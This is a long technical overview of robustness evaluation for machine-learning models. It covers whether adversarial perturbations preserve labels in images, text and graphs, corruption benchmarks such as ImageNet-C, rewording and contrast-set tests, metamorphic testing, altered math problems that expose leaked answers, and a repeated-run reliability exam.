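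## Whether a small perturbation keeps the correct label

Robust accuracy compares the model's answer on an altered image x + δ with y, the label of the original image x. Nobody labels the altered image. The score is therefore valid only under label preservation, the condition that the altered input still has the same correct answer. If O(x) is the answer people would give after looking at x, the condition is

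$$O(x+\delta) = O(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

A budget ε can be so large that some of the allowed changes alter the correct label. It can also be so small that the test gives no evidence of how the model will handle other images. Both problems occur on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

MNIST pixel values run from 0 for background to 1 for full ink. An ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.4 lets any background pixel rise to 0.4 and any fully inked pixel fade to 0.6. So a new stroke can be two thirds as strong as the faded original strokes, which is often enough to change how people read the digit.

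In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for changes that alter the digit people see but not the model's answer. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, found the one closest to the test digit, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that kept each change within the allowed size. Forty people then classified altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

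| Alteration | Share that changed the digit people saw |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A limited number of pixels, by program (about 26 on average in the successes) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One model had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program made at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that now show a different digit.

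Perturbation budgets for photographs are usually much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. These are three to four times the standard budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so they don't cast doubt on the labels behind the main leaderboard scores, though they do cast doubt on the defences some researchers have attempted at 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

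Measuring perturbations with a different distance would not necessarily help. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. Any ℓ2 limit that allows all such noise also allows the pineapple.

They also prove that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Someone could then keep one labelled example per class, give each new image the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake.

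### Synonyms that change a review

Two different sentences never look identical, so attacks on text need another way to limit the change. Many attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's output changes. They convert the old and new words, and often the whole sentences, into vectors (lists of numbers), and accept a replacement only if the vectors are similar enough. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

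*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which the test counted as an error, although most readers would probably agree with the new answer.

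*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that two native English speakers per task judged whether each new sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. They checked grammar with software, which found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

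Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler and added the grammar checker to its search. On three sets of reviews, the average rating for preserving meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across these and two other datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, which shows that most of the original successes depended on loose limits. The classifiers may still fail on some faithful rewordings, because the strict thresholds also reject some good synonyms.

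A change of meaning need not change the label, however. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly by asking 378 people whether reviews were positive or negative. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The 28% mismatch on altered reviews therefore includes roughly 11 points that occur without any attack. The nine attacks in the study varied widely:

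| Attack | Altered reviews that people labelled as in the dataset |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

For the last four, the difference from the original reviews was not statistically significant. With BAE and CLARE, people did little better than chance. Both attacks, like BERTAttack, use a language model to suggest replacement words. They likely did poorly because a suggested word can fit the sentence but mean the opposite of the original, as when "terrible" replaces "good" in a film review.

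TextFooler's 85.9% is consistent with its poor meaning score, because a review can lose much of its content and still be positive. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse in a different task, classifying text as modern or early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only sentiment, so their percentages may not apply to other tasks.

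### Edges that carry the answer

In many graph tests, a model classifies single nodes, for example by assigning topics to papers in a citation network. The budget is usually the number of edges that the attacker may add or remove. Most nodes in real graphs have only a few edges, so a budget that is tiny for the whole graph can be enough to replace all the neighbours of one node. People can't check by eye whether the label is still correct, the way they can with a photograph.

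To determine whether a perturbation keeps the correct label, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated graphs from known probabilities in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. The chance of an edge between two nodes was 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were not. Each node also had numerical features that gave some information about its class. From these probabilities, Gosch and colleagues could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after a perturbation.

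An edge to a node of class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. An edge to class B divides them by 4.2. Suppose a node has three neighbours in A and one in B, and its features say nothing. The classes are about equal in size, so missing edges hardly matter, and the odds for A are

$$\frac{4.2^3}{4.2} \approx 17.6 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 95%. If an attacker adds three edges to nodes in B, the odds become 1 to 4.2, and B is now the right answer with a probability of 81%. A model that still answers A passes the robustness test because it has ignored the evidence.

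Such changes were common in the generated graphs. In one setting, the best possible classifier reached 68.4% accuracy from the features alone and 91.7% with the edges as well. Connecting a test node to one node of the other class changed its most likely class in 9.1% of cases. Two such edges changed it in 25.7% of cases, three in 46.8% and four in 66.6%. In a setting where the features alone gave 99.3% accuracy, four edges changed the most likely class in only 3.4% of cases. The number of edges that can safely be added therefore depends on how much information about the class the edges add to the features.

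Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust when it keeps its answer after a perturbation has changed the true class. In a setting with weak features, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a common graph neural network under a weak attack, and 11.4% under a stronger one. Correcting for over-robustness did not change the ranking of models under strong attacks, but could change it considerably under weak ones.

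The probabilities are unknown for real graphs. In the real dataset Cora-ML, a typical node with a single edge kept its predicted class even after more than ten edges were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness there too, but could not confirm it.

An earlier check compares the graph's degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one edge, how many have two, and so on. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) accepts an altered graph only if a statistical test detects no difference between its distribution and the original's. But swapping the ends of two edges, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B, keeps every node's edge count the same. Enough swaps can rewire the whole graph without changing the distribution. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) omits the check, partly because attacks can satisfy it and remain almost as strong.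 *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead limits the changes around each node. This prevents an attack from replacing a node's whole neighbourhood, but Gosch's results show that changing even one edge can change the correct label of some nodes.

Some problems allow a proof of the new answer. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, used two of them. The first asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, as a = true does for

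$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c)$$

The tester can add or delete terms as long as each bracket keeps a term that is true under the known solution. If no solution exists, deleting terms without emptying a bracket cannot create one, because it only removes ways to make a bracket true.

The other problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If the tester knows the best route, they can add a city between two neighbours on it, provided that the detour is shorter there than between any other two cities. The best new route is then the old one with that detour. The neural solvers that Geisler and colleagues tested often failed on small alterations of these kinds, and wrong labels could not explain the failures. Since the label is known to be correct, the budget only measures how far the test departs from the original problem.

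### When the budget cannot reach the next image

Verifiers usually certify a ball around a known image, meaning all the images within a fixed distance of it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) shows how little such balls can cover. In one example, a test image of a handwritten 1 is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5294 from its closest training image, also a 1. But the network classifies an adversarial example only 0.2 from that training image as an 8. Any certified ball around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to include the test image. The paper reports that balls around training images could certify 0% of test images.

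The distances are large because ℓ∞ measures only the biggest difference at any single pixel. If one writer's stroke falls where another's page is blank, the distance can be close to 1, even when both digits are clear.

A better verifier would not help, since the adversarial example is a real mistake by the network. A more robust network could have larger certified balls, but their size is limited. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5 from mid-grey, so a ball with a radius of 0.5294 around any MNIST image contains the uniformly grey image. The ball around a 1 then overlaps the ball around an 8, and no classifier can give the correct label throughout both. Tramèr's handmade images show that even a budget of 0.4 is too large to preserve labels. In this example, no single ℓ∞ radius is both small enough to preserve the label and large enough to reach the next image of the same digit.

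### Regions defined by neurons

Geng and colleagues propose defining the region by what happens inside the network. In the networks they study, each internal neuron computes a number. If the number is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on; otherwise, the neuron is inactive and passes on zero. For each digit, they list the neurons that are active for at least a share δ of its training images, and those that are inactive for at least that share. This list is the digit's activation pattern. The region contains every possible input that puts all the listed neurons in the listed states, however far apart those inputs are in pixel distance.

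For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, a verifier proved that the network classifies every input in the region as a 1. The region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%). The patterns for the other digits at the same δ cover 71% to 82% of their test images, but Geng and colleagues report the full proof only for the digit 1.

The choice of δ involves a trade-off. With δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a 1. The resulting region covers 99% of the test images but also contains adversarial examples. With δ = 0.90, the pattern includes more neurons, so it is stricter and covers only 11%. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the regions much larger by removing neurons that the proof does not need. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image network, but current verifiers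 could not check them.

The proof concerns the network's answer within a region defined by the network's own neurons. If the network has learned to treat some sevens as ones, those sevens can share the pattern for 1, and the proof will cover them too. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that a verified pattern assigns to the digit 1. They attribute this to the dataset, since the image looks ambiguous to people as well, but the proof alone cannot establish whether the label or the network is right. The regions also differ between networks, so they cannot be used as a common test for comparing models.

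### What people see in adversarial images

Label preservation depends on human perception, and several experiments have tested whether adversarial changes affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers searched for perturbations that would fool ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated the eye's blurring, and limited the change to any pixel value to 32 brightness steps. As a control, they turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them.

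The adversarial versions caused more errors than the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of this design. Its team includes everyone who wrote the earlier paper. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% for the adversarial versions and 8.9% for the controls. Some of the effect may therefore come from perturbations that cover important parts of the picture.

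Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments without a time limit, with 389, 396 and 389 participants and changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps. People saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the size of the change. The results show that people are slightly sensitive to adversarial perturbations. But participants could choose a version without thinking that it showed a cat, so the results are compatible with the original label still being correct.

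Studies of more conspicuous adversarial images disagree about how well people can guess the label a machine will give. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess it, even for images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's answers agreed only weakly with the machine's labels, and that agreement was close to chance after its experiments controlled for which images and answer options were used.

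Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust classifiers categorise images as people do. They took four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training at 4/255 and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. The search produced 1,008 images. Each image went to ten of the sixty participants, who chose between the two classes.

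On the images designed to expose it, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are low partly because of the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given person, and the average over all four has to be 50%. One classifier could still have scored far above the others, but none did.

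Seventeen other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues do not count this as a failure of robustness, because the generated images lie outside the small balls around photographs where training tried to keep the answer fixed. The gap in agreement shows that good behaviour inside those balls is weak evidence of good behaviour between them.

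### The case for a simple bound

One argument for keeping distance bounds is that anyone can apply them and get the same test. Tramèr and colleagues note that researchers adopted the bounds because the broader definition of an adversarial example, any input an attacker has designed that makes a model err, requires someone to decide the correct answer for each input. Geng, Wang and colleagues want to replace the bounds for verifying unseen data, but still call them a "fair and effective testbed" for robustness.

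TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the two attacks had not been held to the same limits. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often (95.0% to 91.1% with loose limits, and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones). TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting worse synonyms.

Reproducibility makes scores comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct. Anyone can reproduce the proof of 87% robust accuracy on MNIST, but that number overstates how often the model agrees with people. The argument is therefore much stronger for small budgets, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where an error on an altered photograph is very likely a real error. For larger budgets, or for edits to words, evaluators can show people a sample of altered inputs alongside unaltered ones, as Tramèr's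 and Dyrmishi's teams did, and publish how often the labels stayed correct along with the score.

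## Image corruptions, rewordings and altered problems as fixed test sets

An adversarial search builds a different test for every model. A tester can instead choose the alterations in advance, apply them once, and give every model the same altered inputs. Nobody can then get a better score by running a weaker search, and people need to check the labels only once. The tester can also choose alterations that happen in ordinary use, such as fog in front of a camera or a typing error.

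What such a test gives up is the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to image corruption as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here c is one way of corrupting an image, and C is the set of these corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. A model can do well on this average and still fail when someone searches for a change that causes an error.

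### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned their definition into ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of this kind. They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, and applied them to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, making 75 altered versions of each. Where they could, they varied the damage between images, so that the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. They asked developers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model performs on kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

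The table shows the corruption errors of ResNet-50, a widely used network at the time. Lower numbers are better, and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, the older network used as the baseline.

| Category | Corruptions, with ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
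| Digital | contrast 71, elastic stretching 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

To compute the corruption error of model f for corruption c, the tester adds up its error rates E over the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

The division compensates for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides objects more than a brightness change does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors.

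Suppose a new model and AlexNet have the following error rates, in per cent, on foggy photographs. The figures are invented, but those for clean images are close to the error rates of ResNet-50 and AlexNet.

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 24 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 280 |
| AlexNet | 44 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 375 |

The corruption error is 280/375, or 75%, so the new model makes a quarter fewer mistakes in fog. But it also started from a much lower error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore give a second measure, the relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at each severity:

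$$\frac{280 - 5\times 24}{375 - 5\times 44} = \frac{160}{155} \approx 103\%$$

By this measure the new model is slightly worse than AlexNet, since fog adds more errors to its total.

ResNet-50's error on clean images was 23.9%, nearly half that of AlexNet, a network several years older, which had an error of 43.5%. Its mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet's, was 76.7%, a reduction of about a quarter. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had hardly changed between the two networks, and that most of the gain on corrupted images came from better classification in general.

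The mCE also depends on choices that have little to do with any particular use. It weights all 15 corruptions equally, although images from a warehouse camera will never contain snow and may have motion blur all day. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that the list includes four kinds of blur but no rotation or partly hidden objects.

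Corruptions at the highest severity may not preserve an image's label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) classes the common corruptions as label-preserving, but *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object so badly that classifying it becomes impractical. If so, part of every model's error at that level is due to the test images rather than the model.

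Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, which measures whether a prediction stays the same under changes too small to matter. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the flip probability, the share of steps between frames at which the predicted class changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so a model that changes its answer three times has a flip probability of 10%. One of the networks that did well used Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken with worst-case changes. The defence still made the network much steadier under ordinary changes.

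### Where corruption scores stand now

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since ResNet-50. DINOv2, a large vision model from 2023, had an mCE of 28.2. Its successor had the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared in *DINOv3* (2025), which included DINOv2.

It is less clear what the improvement means. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that developers now train vision models on vast collections of web images, many of which are already blurred or show JPEG compression, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to the models. A high score may show that a model copes with new kinds of damage, or just that it saw these kinds in training. Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions that even web-sized collections should not contain, and also tested people on them in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, so familiarity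 with the corruptions does not explain all of the progress.

Some models still in use handle corrupted images poorly. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, is still often used as a component of other systems. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its accuracy averages 25.7% over the 15 corruptions, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changes of brightness. These are plain accuracies, so they cannot be compared with an mCE. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday image editing. Each model converts an image into a list of numbers. The edits generally changed these numbers too much for the models to count as robust, and also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them.

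*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of models that answer questions about images, with 14 corruptions across seven benchmarks. Robustness and ordinary accuracy were only weakly correlated, so an evaluator has to measure robustness to damaged images separately.

### Rewordings that should or should not change the answer

No program alters every sentence the way a fog program alters every image, so testers write rules for particular kinds of edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known collection of such rules. CheckList includes simple questions with known answers and two kinds of test that start from an existing sentence.

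In an invariance test, the answer should not change when the input is altered. If a classifier rates "The flight to Leeds was two hours late" as negative, it should give the same rating when "Leeds" is replaced with "York". In the notation of the eight-graph example, the expected behaviour is f(x′) = f(x).

In a directional test the answer should move in a known direction, or at least not move the other way. Adding "I will never fly with them again" to a review should not make it look more positive. If s(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to "positive", the condition is

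$$s(x') \le s(x) + \tau$$

where τ is a small tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a review that goes from 0.30 to 0.36 passes, and one that goes from 0.30 to 0.55 fails. Neither kind of test needs a label for the original sentence, so a tester can run both on thousands of unlabelled reviews.

A suite groups its cases by the ability they test, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors. Luz de Araujo and Roth use such suites for four language tasks. A group's pass rate is the share of its cases that the system passes. The suite's score is the unweighted average of these rates, so a group of fifty cases counts as much as a group of five thousand.

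They also mention two ways a suite can fit its task badly. The sentiment suite has three possible labels, positive, negative and neutral, but the dataset usually used with it has only the first two, so a model trained on that dataset has never seen a neutral example. The suite also checks that names of people and places don't affect the predicted sentiment, but it has no such check for names of organisations, so a model that had learned to associate one airline with negative sentiment could pass every test.

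A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring evidence, as the over-robust graph networks did. In a task where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, changing Leeds to York in both questions doesn't change the correct answer. If the questions are duplicates, changing the city in only one makes their meanings differ, but a model that ignores city names will still label them duplicates.

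Contrast sets test for that failure. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to test items by hand, usually changing the correct answer. For example, "The plot never drags" might become "The plot never stops dragging". The experts also relabelled each edited item, so the edits did not have to preserve the original label. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. The original items evidently allowed shortcuts, such as relying on a word that nearly always went with one answer.

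Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model got an original and all its edited versions right. This is a stricter measure than average accuracy on the same items, because a model that relies on a shortcut will tend to answer either the original or an edited version correctly and miss the other.

### Relations between outputs when nobody knows the answer

Software testers faced the problem of missing answers long before. Someone who writes a program to compute sines may have no independent way to check its output for 1.234. But the sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. The rule that connects the outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

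CheckList's invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations for language, and ImageNet-P's flip probability is the rate at which a model violates one for images. Metamorphic testing suits tasks where labelling is expensive or where more than one answer is acceptable, as when a self-driving car can take a bend at a range of steering angles. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added rain, fog and blur to road images and checked whether the steering angle stayed close to the angle for the clear image. It found thousands of violations in networks that had done well in a public self-driving competition.

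A relation can expose errors, but outputs that satisfy it may still be wrong. A program that returns 0 for every number satisfies the sine relation, and a classifier that labels every photograph "toaster" has a flip probability of zero. Testers can reduce the problem by adding relations that require the output to change, such as sin(x + π) = −sin(x), but the program that always returns 0 satisfies that one too. The test therefore also needs a few known answers. One is enough to expose the fault in the sine program, because the sine of π/2 is 1.

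### Altered problems and leaked answers

Fixed tests of language models can also leak into the training data, because developers train these models on text from the web, where test questions are published, often with their solutions. A model that has seen a test item may recall the answer without being able to solve the problem.

Altering a problem can show whether a model has learned the method or memorised the original. For example, the answer to "Amy has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?" is 31. A tester can turn this question into a template in which the name can change and there are a boxes of b pencils, with c pencils given away. The answer is always ab − c. With 4 boxes of 15 and 7 given away, a model that has learned the method will answer 53, but one that has memorised the original may still answer 31.

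In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and filled in each template 50 times to produce 50 versions of the same 100-question exam. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the original. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

They also drew attention to how much scores varied between versions. The gap between the best and worst exam was more than 12 points for one small model, Gemma2-9B, and about 15 for another. Much of this could be chance. If a model gets each question right with a probability of 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

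$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$$

points. Among 50 such exams, the best and the worst will typically differ by about 18 points. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much harder than others, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is no evidence by itself that the model treats the versions differently. The drop from the original to the average of the new versions is better evidence, though new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

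The most striking result came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. For example, a problem about picking fruit included the detail that five of the pieces were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. Leaked answers cannot fully explain the drop, because a model that recalled the original answer would have been right. The models seem to have learned to treat every number in a school problem as relevant to the answer.

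In the same year, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8K, without using templates, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models that were better at reproducing the text of GSM8K tended to show larger gaps, which suggests leakage. The strongest models showed little or no gap.

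Later studies used harder material. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edited 279 competition problems in two ways. The simple edits left the original solution method usable, while the hard edits were also small but made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points on the hard versions. Some of the loss must come from the problems being harder, but the study also found models applying the original method even where it no longer worked. Contrast sets are designed to expose this fault, which changing only names and numbers would not have revealed.

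In 2026 Kim, Gu and colleagues studied the errors that remain when models solve nearly all template problems. They tested capable but fairly small or cheap models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found that certain settings of a template caused errors repeatedly while others were safe. A system with 99.999% reliability fails about once in 100,000 runs, so a tester who samples at random needs about that many runs to see a single failure. By sampling more from the settings where failures cluster, Kim and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156.

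A model's results can depend on the wording of the instructions as well as on the problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. Larger models were not reliably more consistent across these versions than smaller ones.

An altered problem is a useful test only if its answer key is correct. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* finds wrong labels throughout popular benchmarks and argues that these labels hide real failures. When a few per cent of the answers are wrong, evaluators get used to attributing a model's last few errors to the key. A template avoids most wrong answers because a formula computes each one, but a mistake in the formula spoils every problem made from that template.

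### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough recent test of this kind is Humanity's First Exam, which combines altered questions with repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues at Google published it in November 2026. They began with errors that people had posted on social media after new models came out, and sorted the abilities involved into narrow categories such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions, each of which had to be easy to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge to answer. A wrong answer had to look absurd, and at least one of five existing models had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts.

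The final version of Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one public example, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. Images are included in 79 of the families, and the other 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that they cannot leak into training data.

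The main score is much stricter than single-try accuracy. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four runs, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but their average on the main score was 85.8%.

| Model | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (the best) | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
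| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

All five leading models could solve every family at least some of the time, but not consistently. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a sampling error of about 4.5 points either way, so a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better. Kelly and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole families, because four variations of one question carry less information than four unrelated questions.

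### Independent slips and stubborn failures

Some of the fall from 97.8% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra is simple arithmetic. If $p_{v}$ is the chance that a model answers variation v of a family correctly on one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing the family is

$$p_1^4 \times p_2^4 \times p_3^4 \times p_4^4$$

If every question had the same 97.8% chance, this would be

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

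and Astra would pass 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors cannot be spread evenly. They must be bunched in a small number of families.

At a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, the model gets 2.2% of answers wrong, as many errors as if it missed the same 12 of the 544 questions on every try. The number of families it fails depends on which questions it gets wrong.

| How the same number of errors might be spread | Families passed |
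|---|---|
| Evenly, as independent slips on every question | 70% |
| 24 questions wrong half the time, each in a different family | 83% |
| 12 questions always wrong, each in a different family | 91% |
| 12 questions always wrong, filling three whole families | 98% |

Astra's result is close to the third row. Astra solved every family at least once, which rules out the last row. But other arrangements would also give about 91%, such as Astra getting 24 questions, two in each of 12 families, wrong half the time. Only the results for individual questions can distinguish these cases, which is why each question is run several times as well as varied.

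If a model errs at random on one run in ten, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 90% to 97.2%. If it always miscounts the mugs in a certain picture, asking again produces the same wrong count. Rojas observes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. If the same steps failed on every run, the model would always complete some long tasks and never complete others.

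*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) introduced another consistency score, G-Pass@k, which lets the evaluator choose what share of k attempts must be correct. At 100%, the score is as strict as Google's for a single question, while a lower share allows occasional mistakes.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam are probably lower than these models would get on everyday questions, because each question was included only if some model had already answered it incorrectly. This selection puts the exam between a fixed test and an adversarial search. The filtering used five older models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and newer models from the same companies may share some of their weaknesses.

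Human performance under the same rule is also uncertain. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, with an average accuracy of 90.8% on one attempt, below that of the leading models. If the raters' mistakes were independent, a person would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. Human errors are probably bunched too, so the true figure could be much higher, but the single-attempt result gives no reason to assume it would be close to 100%.

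## How test cases are selected from existing data

Because a selection test keeps the original samples and labels, the tester decides only which samples go into the test and, in some designs, which go into the training set.

### The procedure

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose training and test samples differ in ways that occur in practice. In one, a model classifies satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use.

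1. Name the property. Here, a model that learned from old satellite images should also work on new ones, in every part of the world.
2. Find an attribute in the dataset that tracks the property. Each image comes with its year and region.
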